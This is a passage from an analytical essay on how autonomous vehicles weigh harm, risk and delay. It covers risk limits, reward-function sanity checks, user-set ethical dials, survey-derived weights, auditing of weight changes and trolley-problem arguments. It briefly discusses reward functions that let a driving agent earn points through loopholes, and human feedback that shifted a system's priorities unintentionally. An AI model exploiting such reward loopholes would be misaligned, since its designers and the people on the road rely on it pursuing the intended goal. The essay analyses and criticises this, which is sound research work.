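Adding up risks also has a drawback, because the vehicle might crawl past people who are in no real danger. The planner assigns almost everyone nearby a small chance of a collision, so the risks to 200 people on a pavement, at 0.0001 each, add up to 0.02, twice the risk of the pedestrian in the table. Ignoring risks below a small threshold would help, but someone would have to choose that threshold too.

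### A maximum acceptable risk

The Munich planner sets a maximum acceptable risk that a trajectory cannot offset by saving time. It sorts candidate trajectories into four validity levels, placing those that exceed the limit in a lower level, and chooses from the highest level that contains any.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* illustrates this with a vehicle behind cyclists. Overtaking would exceed the risk limit and staying behind would not, so the vehicle stays behind, however long that takes. If the road widened and the risk of overtaking fell below the limit, the planner would compare the two options by their total cost, including comfort and progress. When the planner has no valid trajectory, it minimises only the risk terms until it finds one. During that time it ignores comfort and progress, so it does not penalise hard braking.

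The developers leave the value of the limit open and call for public debate about it. They argue that society already sets such limits implicitly, through speed limits and rules on safe distances, and suggest the safety of human drivers as a first indication of where to set the limit. If the limit were very low, every trajectory on a busy street might exceed it, and the planner would then ignore travel time. If stopping had the lowest risk, the vehicle would stop and might not start again.

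The limit also applies to one manoeuvre at a time. If it were one in a million, a fleet making ten billion manoeuvres a year could cause expected harm equal to 10,000 deaths without exceeding it. People whom vehicles pass often, such as cyclists on a commuter route, would accumulate more risk than others under the same limit. A limit on each manoeuvre therefore needs to be combined with a check on the total risk to each group.

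### Limit, priority or weighted sum

A designer can relate harm and time in three basic ways: a hard limit on risk, a strict priority for safety, or a weighted sum of the two. Each can lead to a different choice from the same estimates. In this invented example, risk is expected harm per million passes, and the weighted sum adds 0.5 for each second of delay.

| Trajectory | Risk | Delay | Weighted sum |
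| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay behind | 2 | 20 s | 12 |
| Pass slowly with a wide gap | 4 | 8 s | 8 |
| Pass quickly | 10 | 0 s | 10 |

If the only rule about risk is a hard limit of 12, the vehicle takes the fastest permitted trajectory, which is the quick pass. If safety has strict priority, the vehicle stays behind. With the weighted sum, it passes slowly.

The hard limit is easy to explain and test, but below it the vehicle gains nothing by reducing risk, so it treats a risk of 11.9 the same as zero. A strict priority considers time only to break ties, and two estimated risks are almost never exactly equal. Engineers would have to treat small differences in risk as ties, and the largest difference they allow then acts as an exchange rate between risk and time. A weighted sum rewards every reduction in risk, but a long enough delay can justify almost any risk. If staying behind took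 200 seconds, it would score 102, and the vehicle would accept a pass with a risk of 100.

The Munich planner combines a limit with a weighted sum, which avoids the worst fault of each. The limit rules out the pass with a risk of 100, and the sum rewards a wider gap among the passes that remain. The weights still matter a great deal, because most driving takes place well below any plausible limit.

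### What crash rate would a reward function accept?

In reinforcement learning, software learns to drive by trial and error, collecting points from a reward function. The points over a whole drive add up to a utility, so the reward function contains an exchange rate too. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight sanity checks for such functions:

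1. Does it reward a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of the results of driving?
2. Does it rank two drives in the order people would?
3. What crash rate does it tolerate?
4. Can the vehicle earn points through a loophole, for instance by driving in circles?
5. Does it leave out a result that matters?
6. Does it count the same result twice?
7. Did its designers tune it by trial and error until the vehicle drove well?
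8. Does the publication describe the whole problem, including time steps and when a drive ends?

Failing one of the first four checks shows that something is wrong with the function, while failing one of the others is a warning. The team reviewed 19 publications and found that at least 13 used functions that rewarded particular ways of driving. Some of these incentives work against people outside the vehicle. A penalty for changing lanes discourages the vehicle from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, and a penalty for touching the opposite lane discourages it from giving a cyclist room.

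For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine functions for which they could estimate both scores, seven scored the drive with the crash higher. One of the nine, published with the open driving simulator CARLA, is listed by the team as giving one point per metre of progress and deducting 0.00002 points for the greatest possible collision damage. That deduction equals the points for 0.02 millimetres of progress, although a crash also ends the drive, so the car can't earn more points.

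The third check asks how often the vehicle could crash before the function preferred to leave it parked. If G is the score of a drive and p the share of drives that succeed, the function is indifferent when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

In the team's illustration, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a successful trip 10. Driving and staying parked have equal expected scores when the probability of success, p, is 0.25, so driving scores higher even if almost three trips in four end in a crash. On a one-kilometre route, that is one collision every 0.83 km.

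The two functions that ranked staying parked above the crash are less extreme but still lenient on crashes. One, for crossing junctions, gives 1 point for a successful crossing and −10 for a collision, and deducts 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that waits until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Assuming a successful crossing takes five seconds, it scores 0.75, and a crash halfway through scores about −10.1. Driving therefore scores higher on average than waiting as long as the car crashes in fewer than about one crossing in six.

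Even the strictest of the nine functions would rate a car as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. The functions came from research projects in simulators, one of them a racing game, so the results are weak evidence about cars on the road. They also show what crash rate a function would rate as acceptable, not how a trained car would drive, since avoiding a crash still improves the car's score when it sacrifices nothing else.

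Designers have a practical reason to use small crash penalties. A system that is just learning to drive crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, it learns never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also suggest expressing every result in money, which would replace arbitrary weights with prices that people can dispute, such as the existing value of a statistical life.

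A reward for progress is harder to design than it looks. If a function rewards the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would much prefer the second. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating reward functions apart from manual checks like this one, and describes some of them as impractical for a task as complex as driving. It recommends automatic validation, perhaps starting with software that generates critical traffic scenarios.

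### Limiting risk during training

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) compares two ways of adding risk to an ordinary driving reward. Both use a risk score that combines the Munich planner's average, equality and worst-harm terms. The first method subtracts this score from the reward with a fixed weight. The second sets a limit on the score and adjusts the weight during training, raising it when the average score is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. With the second method, designers choose how much risk to allow, and training determines how heavily risk counts against the rest of the reward.

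The driving reward needs such a supplement. It deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road, and 10 for hitting a vehicle. If the simulator awards points every tenth of a second, driving at a desired speed of 10 m/s adds about 8 points a second. A crash halfway through any trip longer than about four seconds would then score better than standing still, so the reward alone would fail the second sanity check.

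The agents trained on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo and then drove in 75 new ones. The table shows the average risk for the agents that considered everybody's risk and for one trained on the driving reward alone.

| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving reward alone | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Risk as a fixed penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Risk limit of 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
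| Risk limit of 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Risk limit of 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Tighter limits reduced the risk both to others and to the vehicle itself. In one scene, a cyclist rode ahead on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The agent trained on the reward alone tried to overtake with an uncomfortably small gap, while the agent with a limit of 0.6 stayed behind. During training with a limit of 1.0, all the agents ended up with similar average rewards, so the extra safety apparently did not reduce speed or progress much.

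This suggests that a vehicle can become much safer without driving much more slowly, but it does not show that limits work better than penalties. Li and Okhrin report only one weighting of the penalty, and a larger penalty might have done as well as the limits. The results also varied widely between scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.074 around the lowest average of 0.071.

A limit of this kind is also weaker than the Munich planner's. It applies to the expected risk over a whole drive, so quiet moments can offset a very dangerous one. It is also only a training target, and the agent did not consistently meet it when the researchers removed either the agent's memory of earlier moments or the extra practice on rare dangerous events.

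### When the law, the cyclist and the passenger disagree

Overtaking a cyclist can also involve breaking a traffic rule, which measures of harm and time don't capture. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) gives each party a score from 0 to 1 for how well the vehicle respects that party's reasons. The driver's score falls after the vehicle spends ten seconds close behind the cyclist. The cyclist's score falls when the vehicle comes within eight metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than five seconds. A policymaker's score falls when the vehicle crosses the centre line. If any score drops below 0.7, the software looks for a new path and can reduce the penalty for crossing the line.

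In the simulation, an ordinary controller followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds. With the supervision added, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The vehicle then briefly crossed into the oncoming lane, passed the cyclist and finished in 18 seconds. The cyclist also benefited, because the car was no longer following closely.

The scores imply an exchange rate between waiting time and distance over the centre line, although nobody set one. Because all the scores fall at the same rate, a second of waiting beyond the first ten lowers the driver's score as much as a metre over the centre line lowers the policymaker's. The driver's score falls to 0.7 after about 1.8 extra seconds, and the policymaker's falls to 0.7 at about 1.8 metres. None of the three scores measures the danger to an oncoming driver. The researchers simulated only one scenario and acknowledge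 that their method detects a conflict between reasons but does not determine how to resolve it.

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes how 18 experts responded to a similar case. A vehicle taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. A double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. Only one expert, the one with a legal background, said that the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. Several others thought it should overtake despite the line. The researchers asked what would happen next, and some experts volunteered what should happen, so these answers are not a full count of the experts' opinions.

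From the interviews, the researchers derive an order of priorities in which safety always comes first and the vehicle may break the law in carefully limited cases if safety is fully maintained. Taken literally, this forbids trading any safety for other goals, but crossing the line adds some risk of a head-on collision. Some experts replied that staying behind is risky too, because a slow vehicle disrupts traffic. Which risk is greater depends on the road, and if crossing is even slightly more dangerous, an engineer still has to decide how much extra risk the passenger's meeting is worth.

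## Changing the function for new situations, places and users

A utility function can adapt in two ways. Coverage, which comes with the design, is its ability to score a situation that nobody foresaw, where a list of rules may give no answer or contradict itself. Adjustment means giving the same function different weights, for instance for another country or owner. Somebody must choose those weights, and the choice can favour some road users over others.

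### A trench and a bed of wet concrete

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of a traffic code, with three rules for a straight road with a solid double line: do not cross into the opposite lane, do not drive onto the pavement, and do not exceed the speed limit. If workers have left a trench across the vehicle's lane, a vehicle with only these rules would drive into it, because none of them mentions trenches. If programmers add a rule against driving into holes, the rules forbid every way forward. Goodall expects such gaps in any list of rules, because vehicles will keep encountering freak accidents and new road designs. Where his own proposed rules conflict or do not cover a situation, he wants the vehicle to "brake and evade", but this does not settle whom it should endanger by evading.

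An expected-harm function can handle a trench in the vehicle's lane without a specific rule for trenches. Suppose, using invented figures, that driving into the trench has a 90% chance of causing the occupant a harm of 0.1, an expected harm of 0.09. Crossing the centre line has a one in 10,000 chance of a head-on collision that causes a harm of 0.5 to each of two people, an expected harm of 0.0001. Stopping may be safer still, but if the trench will be there all day, the delay rules it out. The vehicle therefore crosses the line, as most drivers would.

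Now suppose the workers have filled the trench with wet concrete, level with the road. Driving through it injures nobody and takes no extra time, so a vehicle whose function counts only injury and delay will do so. *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) mentions concerns about robotaxis that drove into wet concrete in work zones or did not make room for emergency vehicles. A function that counts only collisions could produce both kinds of incident, though these may have had other causes, such as a failure to recognise the concrete. Such a function gives the vehicle no reason to let an ambulance pass, because delaying the patient inside does not cause a collision.

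A function can therefore have gaps too, and they are harder to notice than gaps in a list of rules. A function that omits something important still returns a score, and the vehicle acts on it. With a list of rules, the vehicle may stop when two of them conflict, and an engineer can find out why.

Gros and colleagues (2024) argue that an explicit function lets a vehicle follow society's values even in situations outside its training data. This is true of how the function scores outcomes, but less so of the estimates it uses. In the hybrid design they recommend, neural networks recognise objects and predict movements, while a separate layer of explicit models reasons about the scene and applies the function. If the networks were never trained on trenches, they may fail to recognise one, and the layer would then calculate the expected harm as if the road were intact.

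### The ethical knob

The simplest way to adjust a function is to let the passenger do it. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a control with three settings: altruistic (other people come first), impartial (everyone counts equally) and egoistic (the passenger comes first). They also describe a continuous version, in which the passenger chooses a weight x between 0 and 1 for their own life, and other people's lives get 1 − x. The vehicle multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the option with the lower result.

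The table lists their examples, in which swerving endangers one passenger and going straight endangers one other person.

| Passenger's weight x | Passenger counts as much as | Passenger's risk if the car swerves | Other person's risk if it goes straight | The car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 other person | 50% | 70% | swerves |
| 0.6 | 1.5 people | 50% | 70% | goes straight |
| 0.6 | 1.5 people | 50% | 90% | swerves |
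| 0.95 | 19 people | 10% | 100% | goes straight |
| 0.99 | 99 people | 2% | 100% | goes straight |

The second column gives the occupant weight, x / (1 − x), which rises slowly in the middle of the dial and very steeply near the end. Turning the dial from 0.5 to 0.54 raises the weight from 1 to about 1.2, while the same turn from 0.95 to 0.99 raises it from 19 to 99. A passenger might think of that last turn as a minor adjustment, but it would make other people's lives count for about a fifth of what they did before.

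The case for the knob is mainly legal. A driver who kills someone to save her own life can often plead necessity, if she faced a serious danger that she did not cause and could not otherwise avoid, and the harm she did was proportionate. A programmer faces no such danger when writing the car's code. Contissa and colleagues therefore conclude that no legal system could justify programming a car to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger, even though the law might excuse a driver who did the same. If the passenger sets the knob, the person whose life is at stake makes the choice, and the defence may apply again. When nobody in the car is at risk, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths.

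This argument is weakest on timing, because the passenger may set the knob months before any emergency, when there is no danger to justify the choice. Contissa and colleagues accept that choosing in advance removes another common excuse, that the driver did not act but only let the car continue, but they do not explain why the plea of necessity should still be available. They also doubt that the defence would cover the last row of the table, where the passenger avoids a 2% risk by causing a certain death.

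User settings favour the passenger, a problem that Gogoll and Müller's single mandatory setting is meant to solve. Contissa and colleagues would let each legal system limit how selfish a setting may be and hold the manufacturer liable for settings that exceed the limit. They also expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings. Higher premiums could discourage selfishness and help compensate victims, but they would also let wealthy passengers pay to put other people at greater risk.

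A regulator could keep some of the knob's appeal by allowing passengers to turn it only from impartial towards altruistic. People outside the car would then be no worse off because of a passenger's choice. Other passengers still might be, since a parent who chose the altruistic setting would also be choosing it for the children in the back seat.

### Switchable moral profiles

The ethical valence theory of Evans and colleagues changes more than one weight. It gives every road user a claim not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that person first. A moral profile then determines how the vehicle balances the people inside it against the people outside.

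1. The vehicle checks whether every available action would endanger its passengers, endanger somebody else or break a traffic rule. If so, it treats the situation as a dilemma.
2. For each action, it estimates each road user's harm by multiplying the change in velocity by a factor for vulnerability. It averages over the places where the action might take the car.
3. It ranks the road users by valence.
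4. It chooses an action according to its moral profile.

Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the car's passengers in severe danger. Threshold egoism protects the passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence in severe danger. A frontal crash counts as severe when the change in velocity exceeds 7.78 m/s, and a collision with a pedestrian when it exceeds 6.94 m/s.

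In their worked case, the car must hit an oncoming car, a pedestrian under 18 or a wall.

| Initial speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | hits the wall | hits the pedestrian |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | hits the pedestrian | hits the wall |

At the higher speed, each profile does the opposite of what its name suggests. Hitting the wall or the other car would severely harm the passengers, so the altruistic profile protects the passengers instead of others. Hitting the pedestrian would severely harm her, so the egoistic profile no longer puts the passengers first. A buyer who chose the altruistic profile to protect children would have a car that hits a child at 54 km/h. If the changes in velocity rise evenly between the two speeds, the altruistic profile switches at about 33 km/h, and a difference of 1 km/h could determine whether the car hits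 her. A weighted sum would also switch at some point, but only where the two options have nearly equal scores.

The ranking of people can itself introduce bias. In the sample ranking, young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. An adult on foot therefore ranks below a teenager protected by a car. The vehicle in the worked case carries three people, one young person and two adults, but ranks below the oncoming car, which carries two, one young and one old.

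Evans and colleagues offer the ranking only as an example. They acknowledge that the German ethics commission's ban on distinguishing people by personal features would leave little to rank by except the type of road user. They also suggest that local research could set the valences, so the ranking of old and young might reverse between cultures.

The theory applies only in dilemmas. In ordinary traffic, a conventional planner guided by performance and efficiency chooses the car's speed and how much room it leaves. Changing the valences for a city would therefore not affect how closely vehicles there normally pass cyclists.

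### Asking the public

A society could choose the weights together instead of leaving them to each owner. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) proposes a framework for doing so. Its utility function depends on the outcome, who acts, what they do and how the people judging the action experience it. Two manoeuvres that cause the same injury can then score differently if the car swerves into somebody in one and only fails to avoid them in the other. People would experience possible futures in simulations, perhaps in virtual reality, before rating them. Society would update the function regularly as opinions and knowledge changed.

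Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, give a formula for combining people's ratings:

U = Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢₙ fᵢₙ(Cᵢ)

Each Cᵢ is a group of related, measurable factors, such as injury or legality. Person n chooses a function fᵢₙ, which sets how the score changes as the factor increases, and a weight wᵢₙ. Each person's weights add up to 1, so the process resembles a vote that people can split between factors. People have to agree on the list of factors, how to add up the scores and a way to check the results, such as public satisfaction with the vehicles, but they can disagree on the weights. Legal rules can limit the function, and a panel of experts could stand in for the whole population.

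The formula counts everyone's preferences equally, but people do not bear equal risk. Suppose 90 of a town's 100 residents drive and give cyclists' safety a weight of 0.1, while the other ten cycle and give it 0.6. The average is 0.15, so the people most likely to be hurt have little effect on how well the vehicles protect them. The framework describes what a society wants, and its designers call it non-normative, so any standard of fairness for rejecting a majority's choice would have to come from the legal constraints.

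### What 87 participants' choices produced

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, built a function of this kind from data. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and excluded two who failed checks. Each participant saw 24 of 30 written scenarios and chose between two actions or declined to choose. The actions differed in six attributes:

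- physical harm
- psychological harm
- the victim's responsibility for the danger
- "fair innings", meaning how much of a full life the victim has already had
- whether the vehicle breaks the law
- environmental harm

The resulting function has two stages. If one action causes at most a minor injury and the other a severe injury or death, the vehicle chooses the less harmful action. Otherwise, it scores each action by adding up weights estimated from the participants' choices, and chooses the one with the higher total. Gros and colleagues imposed the first stage because physical harm had dominated everything else in a pilot study.

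Severe injury and death are in the same group, so only their weights distinguish them, and other attributes can outweigh that difference. The next table applies the published weights for life-threatening scenarios to two pairs of actions that are otherwise alike.

| Action | Physical harm | Other attribute | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kill somebody without breaking the law | −0.697 | 0 | −0.697 |
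| Severely injure somebody through a severe traffic violation | 0.455 | −1.87 | −1.415 |
| Kill somebody at the end of life | −0.697 | 0 | −0.697 |
| Severely injure somebody who has lived part of a life | 0.455 | −1.77 | −1.315 |

In the two pairs, the function selects killing somebody without breaking a traffic law over injuring somebody by breaking one, and killing an old person over injuring a younger person. The model that the weights come from predicts that about two in three participants would make each choice.

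That is hard to reconcile with what the participants said. All of them thought vehicles should always consider physical harm, but only 13% said the same of legality and 10% of fair innings. Several doubted that judging people by age was justified. Gros and colleagues note this gap between principle and practice on age, and add that German law forbids preferences based on age. The individual weights may also be unreliable, because the researchers found 13 pairs of strongly correlated estimates in the life-threatening scenarios. They later simplified the model.

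The model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices it had not been fitted to, compared with 50% for guessing between the two actions. Agreement between participants was 0.29 on a standard measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues reasonably reply that people do disagree about ethics, and suggest separate functions for groups with similar views. A vehicle can follow only one function at a time, so somebody would still have to choose which one it uses.

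Four in five participants were aged 18 to 24 and only 8% travelled mainly by car, so a survey of older motorists might have given age and legality quite different weights. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept, and it shows that a survey can produce a working function. It also shows why a regulator should check what choices a set of weights produces before approving it, since neither choice in the table is obvious from the list of attributes.

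The function's levels of physical harm also don't reflect the number of victims, so one death and five deaths would both score as a fatality. Only 19% of participants thought the six attributes covered everything that mattered.

Researchers can prevent some biases by leaving options out of their surveys. *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rafiee, 2025) surveyed Australians about six dilemmas and excluded choices based on age as discriminatory. This keeps a majority's preference for the young out of the results, but it gives the researcher great influence over what the public can say. The survey told participants the legal position in each case, and one option was a system that chooses at random among the outcomes it considers justified. One dilemma asked whether a car should kill its passenger, kill a motorcyclist without a helmet or severely injure one in full protective gear, so participants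 could still penalise a motorcyclist for taking precautions.

### The same pedestrian across a border

Gros and colleagues expect other countries to repeat the experiment and derive their own weights, which is understandable given the cultural differences in the Moral Machine results. These weights would affect how close vehicles drive to people. In the earlier example, a vehicle drove midway between two people because both counted equally, and every extra 20 centimetres of room halved the chance of a collision. If one of them is crossing illegally, a vehicle in a country that halves the weight of people who break traffic rules would drive 10 centimetres closer to her than a vehicle in a country that does not, and her chance of being hit would be 41% higher.

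Countries already have different speed limits and traffic laws, so some variation in risk is normal. It also makes sense to estimate probabilities from local data, because pedestrians behave differently in different cities and accurate predictions protect them. A local weight that makes a person's injury count for less is harder to justify, because the injury is no less likely or serious, and a visitor would have had no vote on the weight.

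### Rules first, then learning

Goodall's plan to start with explicit rules and add learning and explanations later has three phases. The first uses rules most people agree on: injury is better than death, property damage is better than injury, and vulnerable road users come first. Developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists would agree on open standards. If two options would cause similar injuries, the vehicle would choose between them using a safety metric. Goodall suggests basing this metric on the estimates of the value of life that doctors use, for instance to choose who receives an organ transplant. That could bring age back into the function, since such estimates may depend on how long a patient is likely to live.

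In the second phase, a neural network learns from simulations and from recordings of crashes and near-crashes. People score the possible actions without the time pressure of a real emergency, so their scores should reflect what they think is right better than their reflexes would. The rules from the first phase still apply as limits. Goodall warns that a network trained on too narrow a set of examples can learn morals that nobody intended.

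The third phase translates the network's decisions into rules that people can read, so that engineers can find and correct mistakes. The rules do not represent every decision accurately, so a clear explanation could still be wrong.

Goodall thought the second phase needed software that did not yet exist. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment close to that phase. It used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of actions, one model learns to predict their preferences, and a second learns to choose actions the first rates highly. When braking cannot prevent a collision, the system takes over and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

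The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing, and represented each as a list of 40 numbers, such as speeds and pedestrian counts. Under their rulebook, the correct utilitarian action was whichever hit the fewest pedestrians, and the correct Kantian action was always to stay on course. Two people without training in ethics, both college students or from a similar background, supplied the comparisons. The preferences learned from these comparisons made up 70% of the reward, and built-in safety constraints made up the other 30%.

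The Kantian version learned to stay on course every time. Mbrice and colleagues say this shows only that the training worked, because a program that ignored the scenario would do equally well. The utilitarian version gave the rulebook's answer in only 17 of 40 tests (42.5%), but accuracy peaked at 90.3% when the researchers removed the human feedback. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the system learned ethics from humans "as humans live it".

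The results do not support such a broad conclusion. The version trained on feedback never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would have answered more of them correctly. An aversion to causing harm might explain a preference for staying on course, but not why the system swerved right and never left. A training failure is at least as likely, since the reward model fitted noise in the raters' preferences, according to the paper's own analysis. Self-sacrifice is also an odd explanation, because if the rulebook counts only pedestrians, as the paper defines it, sacrificing the passengers to save pedestrians would match the utilitarian answer.

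The comparison between the two versions is also uneven. The 90.3% score is a peak rather than a final result. It is probably an average from the training run, because no whole number of scenarios out of 40, 160 or 200 gives that percentage. Each scenario involved a single decision, and the driving simulator images were only illustrations. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that their findings describe two raters and may not apply to anyone else.

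The experiment does support a narrower warning. The developers intended the system to minimise casualties, but feedback from two people was enough to change its priority, and the new priority was not written anywhere in the code. Goodall's plan would have limited the damage by keeping the agreed rules in force. The paper's design includes optional penalties for hitting pedestrians, which could have done the same, but they were off by default.

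### Who may change the weights?

In a 2024 paper, Gros and colleagues suggest making developers responsible for how well the vehicle perceives, predicts and drives, while regulators oversee the function that contains its ethical priorities. This separation is useful because the manufacturer has a commercial reason to favour its customers. However, it is incomplete, because developers also set detection cut-offs and choose how to predict injuries, and those choices can alter a group's protection as much as a weight in the function does.

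Somebody might also change the weights without permission. Aliman and Kester warn that malicious actors could modify a function while it is in use. They suggest using a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter secretly. The record could show who changed a weight and when, but not whether the change was fair.

Crash statistics would reveal a harmful change, but far too slowly. Goodall cites a calculation that an automated vehicle would have to drive 725,000 miles without any crash to show with 99% confidence that it crashes less often than human drivers, and 300 million miles without a fatal one. Detecting a shift in risk between cyclists and passengers would probably take even longer, and the count would have to restart after every software update.

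An auditor would therefore need to test each change before release. The vehicle could drive the same large set of simulated scenarios with the old and new weights, and the auditor could compare the risk to each group of road users. The size of a change to a weight is a poor guide to its effect. In the earlier cyclist example, raising the occupant weight from 1.5 to 1.7 would look minor in a list of software changes, but it would be enough to make the vehicle pass close to the cyclist.

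The test should include user settings and regional versions, because a function that is fair by default may be unfair at extreme settings. Vehicles would also have to record which weights they were using at the time of a crash, so that investigators could tell whether the passenger, the manufacturer or the regulator had chosen the priority that put somebody in danger.

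## Whether the lowest total harm is the right aim

An audit can establish whether a vehicle minimises total harm, but not whether minimising total harm is the right aim. Suppose two people step into the road against the signal, too close for the vehicle to stop. A vehicle that minimises total harm will swerve onto the pavement and kill one person walking there, because braking in its lane would kill both people in the road.

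A vehicle that follows the braking default would stay in its lane. But the main reason for that default is that swerving is unreliable, so the default does not show what would be right if the swerve were certain to work.

### The argument from mutual advantage

The best case for minimising total harm relies only on self-interest. Gogoll and Müller, who proposed a single mandatory setting, reason that people don't know which position they will occupy in a future crash, so a self-interested person should treat every position as equally likely. Someone equally likely to be any of the three people in the example has a two-in-three chance of dying if the vehicle stays in its lane and a one-in-three chance if it swerves.

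The same reasoning works for any number of people, because someone equally likely to be in each position does best when the average harm, and so the total, is lowest.

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) use a related argument to defend introducing automated vehicles. They are replying to Lin, who imagined that such vehicles cut American road deaths from 32,000 to 16,000 a year by saving 20,000 people while being involved in 4,000 new deaths. Lin found this troubling because some of the new victims would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that a decision is in a person's interest if it improves her chances at the time, whatever happens later. A glued-in windscreen may delay the rescue of a trapped passenger, who then bleeds to death, but it was still in his interest to have one.

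But they are not utilitarians. They hold that no benefit to others, however large, can justify violating someone's fundamental rights. Their argument therefore fails if automated vehicles raise the risk to an identifiable group, and they accept that this could be a major ethical problem. Gogoll and Müller's argument has no such condition, because they assume that everyone faces the average risk.

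### Who would refuse the bargain?

That assumption is false for many people. In the example, swerving benefits people who are more often crossing against the signal than on the pavement when such an incident happens. The average person gains, because the example has two people in the road for every one on the pavement. But someone who never crosses against the signal can only be the person on the pavement, so a policy of swerving could kill him and would never save him.

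The argument also weakens for someone who always cycles and never rides in an automated vehicle. In the earlier overtaking example with two occupants, passing close caused the cyclist an expected harm of 15 per million passes. Crossing the line caused 2 to the cyclist and 8 to each occupant.

| Person | Close pass | Crossing the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally often in each of the three positions | 5 | 6 |
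| Always the cyclist | 15 | 2 |

The close pass has the lower total harm, and someone who is in each position equally often would agree to it, but anyone who is the cyclist in more than about 38% of such encounters would not.

A defender can point out that even this cyclist is better off with impartial vehicles than with ones that put their occupants first. But she would do better still with vehicles that gave cyclists extra weight, so the lowest total harm is not the aim that best serves her self-interest. The defender could instead ask people to choose as if they did not know whether they cycle or drive. This restores the equal chances, but it requires people to ignore what they know about themselves. The argument then depends on a moral demand for impartiality, which it was meant to avoid.

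Similar reasoning would justify practices that most people reject. In 1975 the philosopher John Harris imagined a survival lottery in which everybody has a number. Whenever one healthy person's organs could save two or more patients, a computer draws a number and doctors kill the person it belongs to. Everybody's chance of an early death could fall, yet few people would want to live under it. A utilitarian can object that the lottery would cause fear, which is less of a problem with cars because people already live with some danger from traffic. But fear does not seem to be the only thing wrong with the lottery, and if there is something else wrong with it, lowering everyone's risk does not always justify killing somebody.

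### Involved and uninvolved people

The philosophers Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White would have the vehicle minimise harm among people already involved in a crash, but would not let it involve anyone else. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, explains that they take the distinction between involved and uninvolved people from early papers on the trolley problem, which offer two ways to draw it.

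The first version relies on Philippa Foot's contrast between a negative right not to be harmed and a positive right to be helped. A person is uninvolved if she would be unharmed when the vehicle takes no action, and her right not to be killed outranks other people's right to be saved. The second version relies on Judith Jarvis Thomson's idea that people's claims depend on their circumstances. Here, a person is uninvolved if she can fairly expect to be safe where she is and has not chosen to enter traffic.

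Both versions protect the person on the pavement in the example, but they disagree about other people.

| Person the vehicle might hit | By rights | By claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian on the pavement beside its path | uninvolved | uninvolved |
| Driver in the next lane | uninvolved | involved |
| Pedestrian on the pavement it is already skidding towards | involved | uninvolved |

The version based on rights is harder to program, because a vehicle that steers many times a second has no obvious way of taking no action. Foot's own view also complicates it, because she thought that the driver of a runaway tram would be killing people whichever way he steered, and so should kill as few as possible. Her distinction permits the swerve if a manufacturer is like that driver, but forbids it if the manufacturer is like a bystander who finds a switch beside the track. The driver seems the better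 comparison, since the manufacturer put the vehicle on the road.

Thomson originally thought the bystander may divert the tram, but Hölzer notes that she later abandoned this view. Appealing to people's claims avoids this dispute because it does not depend on who set the vehicle in motion. It also gives engineers a fairly simple rule, not to drive onto an occupied pavement, and people nearby can predict its effect more easily than the result of a calculation.

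### People who create the danger

Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, objects to the swerve for a different reason. In his version, three friends racing home jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver cannot stop in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where a man is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks swerving would be wrong because the three friends created the danger.

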